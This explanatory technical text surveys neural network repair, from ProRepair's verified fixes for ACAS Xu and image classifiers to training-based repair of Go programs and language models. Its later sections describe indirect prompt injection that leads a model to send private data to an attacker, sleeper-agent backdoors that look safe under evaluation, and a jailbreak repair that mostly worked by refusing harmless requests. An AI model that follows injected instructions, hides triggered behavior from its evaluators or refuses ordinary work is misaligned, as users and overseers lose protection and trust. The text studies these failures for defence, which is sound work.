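ProRepair, the tool that Ma and colleagues developed, changes the early layers of the network, which extract features from the input, and leaves the later layers that classify those features alone. It uses bounds to find out which features the later layers classify correctly. For a single failing input, it works as follows:

1. Run the input through the early layers to get its features.
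2. Draw a small box around these features and compute lower bounds on the margins throughout the box, using only the later layers.
3. If a bound is negative, move the center of the box to the corner where the linear bounds predict the least violation. Repeat until all the bounds are at least zero.
4. Train the early layers by gradient descent to bring the input's features closer to the center of this box, and stop when the network classifies the input correctly.

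In the one-input network, the value entering the first ReLU at x = 1 is 0.75, and the score is −0.5. In a box of radius 0.1 around that value, the lowest score is −0.7. After four moves, the box is centered at 0.35 and its lowest score is 0.1. ProRepair would then adjust the weight and constant inside that ReLU to move the value at x = 1 from 0.75 toward 0.35. The score there turns positive once the value drops below 0.5. At x = −1 the first ReLU is still inactive, so the score stays at −0.5. A pointwise repair with ProRepair can overfit like any other.

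Training moves the features toward the center of the box. If it aimed for the nearest edge instead, the distance to that edge would shrink to zero as the features approached it, the gradient would shrink too, and training could stop just outside the box. Ma and colleagues prove that once the distance to the center is no larger than the radius, the features are inside the box and the output is correct.

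To repair a region, ProRepair adds a loop:

1. Compute linear bounds on the margins of the whole network over the region.
2. Find the input where these bounds predict the largest violation, and run the network on it to see whether it really fails.
3. Repair all the real failures with the pointwise method.
4. Compute the bounds again. Halve each box that is still unproven, choosing the dimension by its width and the slope of the bounds, and return to step 2.

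The loop ends when every box has a proof, or fails when the number of boxes exceeds 10,000. It resembles counterexample-guided repair, but it uses the same bounds to propose failing inputs, guide the splitting and provide the final proof. ART and PatchPro minimize the violation of the bound directly. ProRepair's gradient descent minimizes a distance between features, so a distance of zero at the listed inputs is not yet a proof for the region.

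### Repairing the aircraft networks

Ma and colleagues used ProRepair on 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate Rule 2. It repaired all 36, while APRNN repaired eight. ProRepair took 1 to 21 seconds per network, and APRNN took 20 to 26 seconds when it succeeded. The researchers had to divide the input region into more than 500 parts by hand before running APRNN, while ProRepair split the region automatically into 22 to 445 boxes.

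When it always halved the widest dimension, it repaired 34 of the 36 networks and needed 358 splitting steps on average. When it chose splits using the score that also takes the slopes into account, it repaired all 36 in an average of 150 steps.

Some boxes were too hard to prove with linear relaxation, so ProRepair also called a complete verifier when it reached 100 boxes and again each time the number doubled. A complete verifier always finds the answer given enough time, and it can realistically finish on networks with only 300 ReLUs.

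Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 networks, while Chi and colleagues repaired 35. Ma and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which requires "clear of conflict" to have the best score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The original rule only forbids it from having the worst score.

ProRepair's guarantee covers the rule's whole region in all five dimensions. But Ma and colleagues did not report how many of the network's other answers changed, because the training and test data are not public. Without a comparison on sampled inputs, it is unclear whether ProRepair preserved the rest of the network's advice as well as PatchPro or ART did. The paper does not compare ProRepair with either method.

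### Results with guarantees only at listed inputs

ProRepair's results come from four tasks, and the guarantee differs between them:

| Task | Networks | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | ResNet18 and VGG | The 50 listed images |
| Corrupted digits | Fully connected, six or nine layers | The 100 listed digits |
| Adversarial examples | Small image classifiers | Balls in which some or all pixels may vary |
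| Aircraft rule | ACAS Xu | The whole region of Rule 2 |

For backdoors and corrupted digits, any correction beyond the listed images is an experimental result, not a guarantee.

A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a white square in one corner, appears in the image. Ma and colleagues repaired networks using 50 images with the trigger, then tested them on other images with the same trigger. SEAM, one of the methods they compared, trains the network to forget the backdoor, then retrains it on clean images. SEAM and I-REPAIR also received one percent of the training data, which the provable methods did not need. The table shows results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the network's percent accuracy on clean images, then on unseen images with the trigger.

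| Method | BadNets | Blend | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.6 / 12.1 | 94.8 / 10.0 | 94.4 / 10.0 |
| ProRepair | 90.5 / 89.8 | 90.4 / 68.0 | 92.1 / 62.4 |
| PRDNN | 92.4 / 36.6 | 80.7 / 16.4 | 91.5 / 18.7 |
| APRNN | 92.9 / 30.2 | 77.1 / 16.7 | 92.8 / 15.0 |
| SEAM | 44.0 / 41.3 | 65.5 / 28.7 | 60.2 / 21.2 |
| I-REPAIR | 84.8 / 57.0 | 88.1 / 10.0 | 92.5 / 10.0 |

ProRepair generalized best against all three attacks, although PRDNN and APRNN lost less accuracy in the BadNets test. I-REPAIR corrected none of the 50 listed images for the Blend and TrojanNN attacks, so it predictably corrected almost no others.

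Across 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, ProRepair lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average and corrected about 70 percent of unseen triggered images. Its weakest results were on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where it corrected between 29 and 64 percent. Each repair took at most 2.3 seconds, compared with two to 29 minutes for APRNN and up to six and a half hours for PRDNN.

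PRDNN and APRNN did especially badly on the VGG networks. For a traffic-sign classifier with the Blend backdoor, repair reduced accuracy on clean images from 97.6 percent to 8.4 percent with PRDNN and 5.4 percent with APRNN. To save memory, Ma and colleagues let these methods change only part of one layer, which may have required larger changes there.

These results are encouraging for backdoors but weak evidence about adversarial examples. All the triggered images share one feature, so a repair that makes the early layers ignore it will correct most of them, but the adversarial examples in a ball have no common trigger. The tests also used the original trigger and did not search for a new one that might work against the repaired network.

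For the digits, Ma and colleagues used 15 test sets from MNIST-C, a collection of artificially corrupted MNIST images. They repaired 100 digits at a time and tested on 9,000 others with the same kind of corruption. These are the results for a network with six layers, in percent:

| Method | Other corrupted digits, average of 15 types | Other foggy digits | Clean digits, average |
|---|---|---|---|
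| No repair | 75.3 | 23.2 | 96.3 |
| ProRepair | 88.1 | 81.9 | 95.6 |
| PRDNN | 76.7 | 30.0 | 93.8 |
| APRNN | 80.3 | 56.2 | 93.4 |
| REASSURE | 75.4 | 23.2 | 96.3 |

REASSURE corrected every listed digit but hardly any others, as expected, because each of its patches covers one linear region. ProRepair's gain averaged about 13 points but varied widely between types of corruption. The original network already classified more than 90 percent of the digits correctly on several types, and one type leaves the image unchanged. Most of the gain came from harder types such as fog and brightness.

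Ma and colleagues argue that changing early layers generalizes better because it doesn't alter how the later layers divide features into classes. Their comparison with PRDNN and APRNN fits this explanation, but the methods differ in other ways that could also account for the results. A more controlled test replaced the safe box with a single point found by gradient descent. Accuracy on clean images stayed high, but generalization was worse in every case. Aiming for the middle of a safe box therefore seems to help, perhaps because the features of similar inputs also end up inside it.

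### How many pixels could vary

For adversarial examples, Ma and colleagues left only some of the pixels free to vary. They compared ProRepair with APRNN on MNIST balls of radius 0.1 with 5 to 16 free pixels, and on balls of radius 2/255 with 5 to 10 free input values for two photograph datasets. Both methods worked well on MNIST below ten free pixels. At 16, ProRepair repaired each of 20 balls in under a second, while APRNN needed hours and failed on two. ProRepair also repaired up to 20 such balls together, while APRNN could handle groups only of lower-dimensional balls.

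They then increased the number of free input values on CIFAR-10 to 160 and ran ProRepair with three different ways of computing bounds. Each method received 50 balls at every size. The table shows how many it repaired:

| Free input values | Interval bounds | CROWN-Forward | auto-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

The repair method was the same in every column, so the differences come from the precision of the bounds. Interval bounds were almost as good as the others with 20 free values but useless with 160. Even the most precise verifier failed on nine of the 50 largest balls. Ma and colleagues report that in such cases ProRepair may keep splitting without reaching a proof.

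A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so 160 is about 5 percent of them. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes any of the others. A local robustness test with AutoAttack normally lets every value vary, so a network successfully repaired this way could still fail that test.

In another experiment, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image could vary, and ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 balls, but the radius was only 0.001. Standard MNIST images have 256 gray levels, about 0.004 apart, so the only image in each ball that can be stored in that format is the one at its center. For ordinary image files, the proof is therefore little more than a pointwise guarantee, even though it covers infinitely many inputs. By contrast, a CIFAR-10 ball with 160 free values and a radius of 2/255 can contain about 10^112 different image files.

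The paper reports the success rate of these repairs and the repaired networks' accuracy on clean images. It does not report the result of attacking the repaired networks around other images, so it is unknown whether repairing a few balls made the networks more or less robust elsewhere.

### Network size and the scope of the proof

According to Ma and colleagues, verifiers that always reach an answer can handle networks with hundreds of neurons. Those that rely on linear relaxation can handle around 100,000, but may fail to prove a requirement that the network meets. The computation ProRepair needs grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the neurons in every layer can take eight times as much computation. A repair also needs many rounds of verification, so a network that a verifier can check once may still be too large to repair.

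Working only with the later layers reduces computation. In pointwise repair, the features entering those layers are known exactly, so ProRepair could repair a ResNet18 this way without losing the guarantee. In region-wise repair, the features vary across the ball, so a proof needs a guaranteed range for each one, and computing those ranges requires bounding the early layers too. PatchPro instead estimated the ranges by sampling, which made large networks manageable but lost the proof.

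Better splitting could help with loose bounds. Besides halving a range of inputs, a verifier can split on whether a particular ReLU is active. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes a verifier that uses reinforcement learning to learn which split to make next. In its ACAS Xu experiments, the verifier trained for about two hours on roughly 5 percent of the verification problems and was tested on the rest. Repair changes the weights every round, so a learned splitting rule would have to keep working on networks that were not used in its training.

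Bounds can also support fairness guarantees. For a loan applicant, the region can contain every version of the application that differs only in attributes such as sex or age, and the network must make the same decision for all of them. Because interval bounds use simple arithmetic, a solver can search for a weight change that makes the bounds satisfy this requirement. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. As with image balls, the proof covers only the applicants in the repair set and their altered versions.

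Linear relaxation does not depend on linear regions, so it also works for smooth activation functions. Ma and colleagues repaired backdoored networks that used tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, but these repairs were pointwise. They did not test transformers. Nawas and colleagues repaired vision transformers, but their guarantee also covers only the images in the repair set.

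Even a tight bound on a small network proves robustness only for the radius and images the engineer chose. A proof for radius 0.05 does not cover an alteration of 0.06, and a proof for 100 balls does not cover the ball around another image. An engineer can run the verifier around a sample of images outside the repair set to estimate how often the repaired network is provably robust there. A negative bound around one of these images may mean that the network fails or only that the bound is too loose, and a new attack can sometimes show which.

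## Repair where the failing inputs cannot be written as a region

Region-wise repair works only if someone can write the failing inputs as a set of inequalities, such as those defining a perturbation ball or the range of speeds and distances in an aircraft rule. Language models and game-playing programs also fail on families of inputs, but people can usually describe these families only in words. Engineers therefore repair such systems mostly by training them further on collected failures. No proof covers the inputs they did not collect, so only testing can show how far the repair extends.

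### Why a prompt has no perturbation ball

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are discrete, so they cannot change by a small amount in the way that a pixel can change by 0.01. A neighborhood of all prompts that differ from a given one in at most a few tokens would be the wrong set, because adding "not" to a request can reverse the correct response, while a paraphrase may share no words with the original and still call for the same response. Listing the possible prompts is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of just 20 tokens.

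The board game Go raises a similar problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that it is not obvious what robustness means for a Go program. Instead of a ball of inputs, they use three criteria. The program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an opponent to beat it should take a lot of computation, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer before each move. None of these criteria defines a set of inputs that a verifier could check.

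Even if the failing inputs could be written as a region, model size would make it hard to guarantee the repair. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

### Go programs against new opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. Search length is measured in visits per move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. An earlier adversary program that amateur players can beat won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary exploited KataGo's poor judgment of large ring-shaped groups of stones. Humans can understand this weakness and easily teach a novice to defend against it.

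KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from hand-written positions with such groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two other defences by training new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Known adversaries win | A new adversary wins | New adversary's computation, as a share of the defence's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
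| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single digits | 81% (512 visits) | Under 5% |
| Transformer in place of a convolutional network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) | – |

The first repair overfitted to the known attack, since the new adversary needed only a slight variant of the old strategy. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two newer adversaries to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits. They also trained one that exploited a weakness unrelated to ring-shaped groups. It won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched longer.

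The nine-round defence resembles counterexample-guided repair. In each round, the program played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the updated program. The final program beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the ninth adversary won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary in the table started from an early version of the original attack, without access to the intermediate programs. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but 4 percent at 4,096, so the repeated repairs made the program harder to beat when it searched longer.

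Every adversary in the nine rounds used a ring-shaped group. The groups differed in size, location and the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a human defender. The program apparently learned to handle particular versions of the weakness instead of the weakness in general. One reason may be that nine rounds provide few versions to learn from. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a full defence.

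### Injected prompts before and after a fresh attack

An attacker can hide instructions in an email that a language model reads for a user. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, succeeds if the model follows those instructions instead of the user's request, for example by sending private data to the attacker.

Shi and colleagues included repair for prompt injection in the training of Google's Gemini 2.5. They collected successful injections and paired each with a response that ignored the injection and carried out the user's request. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. To test generalization, they used different conversations and private data from those in the repair set, which included an email tool but not a calendar tool.

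The first test used 1,799 prompts with injections that had been effective against Gemini 2.0, and five tools that were absent from the repair set. The success rate was 92 percent on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then ran three automated attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives their success rates:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
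|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89 to 42 percent, a much smaller improvement than on the old injections. Shi and colleagues say that without the fresh attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The repair carried over to the calendar tool against two of the attacks but hardly at all against TAP.

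These figures do not isolate the effect of the repair, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made attacks written in ordinary language more effective, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow malicious ones better. They also used the same three attacks to produce the repair set, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

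A defence that did not change the weights worked better against TAP. When Shi and colleagues added a written warning about private data after the retrieved text, TAP's success rate on the calendar task fell from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. With the same warning, TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8 percent, so the warning probably provided most of the protection.

A smaller experiment in *PromptSleuth* (2025) shows the same gap. A small language model fine-tuned to detect prompt injections caught every known attack but missed 85 percent of the altered ones.

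Fresh attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each. In 16 of the 24 cases, an attack optimized against the defended model did at least as well as one optimized against the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defence gave the search poor feedback without making the model robust. *RAISED* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an attack program received no reward for most combinations of model and defence, so it had no feedback to learn from. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness. A tester should therefore run both old and fresh attacks, and confirm that the fresh attack works on some model before treating its failure as a sign that another model is robust.

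### Planted triggers

Backdoors are especially hard to repair this way because the trigger may never appear among the collected failures. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to behave maliciously only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behavior persisted through standard safety training, including adversarial training on failures that testers had found without the trigger. In some cases this training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely. The models then looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

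A likely reason is that the repair set allows two solutions. Training can remove the bad behavior entirely, or restrict it to prompts with the real trigger. Both solutions lower the loss on the listed prompts equally, just as many different weights repaired the one-input network at x = 1.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) report a related effect in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted eight keywords in the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, each of which triggered a particular nonsense text. They then trained the model on 10,000 ordinary examples without the keywords. With some settings, this training strengthened the link between the keywords and the nonsense.

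*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports the opposite result. In its experiments on language models, training to remove one backdoor also removed others. The effect on the others grew quickly as the share of training examples containing the trigger increased. The repair set paired a real trigger with the correct response, so a model could not fit it by restricting the bad behavior to that trigger. The researchers propose that a defender could plant a backdoor and train it away to remove unknown ones. Whether this would work in practice depends on how closely an attacker's backdoor resembles the defender's.

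### Training against changes to internal activations

Latent adversarial training brings back a kind of perturbation ball by moving it inside the network. Although tokens are discrete, the network turns them into lists of numbers, called activations, which can change by any small amount. Let f be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g the rest. The objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

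Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds the change δᵢ to the input. Training with δᵢ added to the activations makes the correct output less sensitive to any activation change up to size ε, and nobody has to find a prompt that causes the failure.

This works only if the layer represents similar requests by similar activations. If the activations for all rewordings of a request fell inside the ball, a network that gave the right answer throughout the ball would answer all of them correctly. Casper and colleagues expect failures to be easier to find among activations than among prompts, because later layers represent inputs in a more compressed and abstract form.

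The one-input network from the earlier sections shows both the benefit and the risk. At x = 1 its two ReLUs output 0.75 and 0. If each output may change by up to 0.1, the second ReLU can become active, so the loss now depends on a₂, which gradient descent at x = 1 alone could never change. But the activation ball does not match the inputs that need repair:

| Input or activation pair | ReLU outputs | In the activation ball? | Should the repair cover it? |
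|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0 and 0.75 | No | Yes |
| x = 1.1 | 0.85 and 0 | Yes | No, its correct class is different |
| No such input | 0.85 and 0.1 | Yes | Irrelevant |

A repair that succeeded throughout this ball would therefore have to misclassify x = 1.1, and it would guarantee nothing at x = −1. For a language model, it is even harder to tell which prompts a given ε covers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the change is hard to interpret and that the results depend on the choice of layer. As in ordinary adversarial training, an attack searches for failures, so training does not prove that the repair holds even within the activation ball. Such a proof would require a verifier to bound the output of the rest of the network over the ball. Extending the guarantee to the relevant prompts would also require showing that their activations fall inside it.

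Casper and colleagues compared the method with ordinary adversarial training, which for text meant changing the numbers that represent each token at the network's entrance. They planted triggers in each model, trained it further without them, and then tested it on the triggers and on kinds of attack that had played no part in the training:

| Task | Result of latent training compared with ordinary adversarial training |
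|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Better on 18 new kinds of attack and on triggers in the form of a patch; about equal on triggers made of natural features |
| Detecting descriptions of injury | Slightly better on new attacks and on triggers |
| Text generation | Equal or better at forgetting undesirable text; better at removing triggers with one dataset and worse with another |

In the photograph experiment, ordinary adversarial training made most of the saved networks more vulnerable to the new attacks. Training against one kind of small change can therefore weaken a network against others.

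The comparison is somewhat biased toward latent training, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one for high accuracy and robustness. They also tested the text classifier on existing adversarial examples rather than searching for new ones against the trained model. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. More recently, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reported a better balance between robustness and the computation required, but it tested language models used as classifiers and left robustness in open-ended text generation to later work.

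### Repairs designed by automated researchers

The most favorable evidence for repair by further training comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which describes AI agents repairing ten kinds of failure in language models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). An earlier paper, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reported that an automated agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Both papers came from the same research program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

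In the August study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for open models with two to seven billion parameters. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question, and the agents used the scores to improve their next proposals. They never saw the test questions and could not use them as training data. For each benchmark the score was

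(score after repair − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

so 100 percent means a perfect result and a negative number means the repair made the model worse. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure.

The agents could still have overfitted to the benchmarks that guided them, so Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden for each failure. How much it differed from the others varied:

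| Difference from the guiding benchmarks | Failures tested this way |
|---|---|
| New scenarios from the same benchmark | Power seeking, privacy violation |
| A new dataset or subject area | Sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty |
| A new subject area and a new task format | Prompt injection, social bias |

The top-ranked method beat the unrepaired model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The results for power seeking and privacy are the weakest evidence of generalization, because the hidden questions came from benchmarks that had also guided the search. Prompt injection was a stricter test because the hidden benchmark involved an agent using tools and the other benchmarks did not.

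Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which another language model invents new scenarios and talks to the repaired model over one or more turns. A judge scores the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the average score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1 after the best repair. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, although the repair had closed more than 80 percent of the gap on the benchmarks used to guide it. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the deception repair seems to have been much less effective in unfamiliar conversations than on those benchmarks.

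Side effects were harder to rule out because the tests for them were small. A method was rejected if it caused a clear loss in general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following, but it could still pass with a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repairs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The repair closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Petri scores both guided the search and measured its success, so the 65 percent is not a held-out result.

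### What separates the successes from the failures

The variety of the failures that guide a repair matters. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents just one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9 percent and closed 2.0 percent of it, respectively. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each guided by a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the winning methods had almost no effect on average on the other benchmarks.

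Some of the progress on one jailbreak benchmark came from refusing more requests of every kind. Methods that the study rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for the methods it accepted. Raising c in the one-input network had the same side effect.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also finds that adversarial training is brittle when its examples cover too few attack strategies. But variety alone is not enough. Gemini's repair used thousands of injections and many kinds of conversation, yet TAP still succeeded in nearly all of the calendar tests.

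The backdoor experiments suggest that repair also depends on whether the repair set activates the faulty behavior as an attacker would. Training without any trigger left the behavior in place or strengthened it, while training on one real trigger made other triggers less effective. These experiments used different models and backdoors, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from researchers measuring success differently. The automated-researcher study measured average behavior on benchmark questions and in invented conversations. The Go study trained opponents to beat the repaired program. A repair that does well on the first kind of test can do badly on the second, much as Gemini 2.5 handled old injections better than fresh ones.

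For sycophancy, the average may be the more useful measure, because most users are not searching for the prompt that makes a model flatter them. Jailbreaks and prompt injection involve an attacker who can keep trying until something works. The benchmarks and audits Chen and colleagues used do not include an attack optimized over many attempts against the repaired model. Their prompt-injection repair did well in a new format and in new conversations, but it could still fail under the kind of attack that exposed Gemini's remaining weaknesses.
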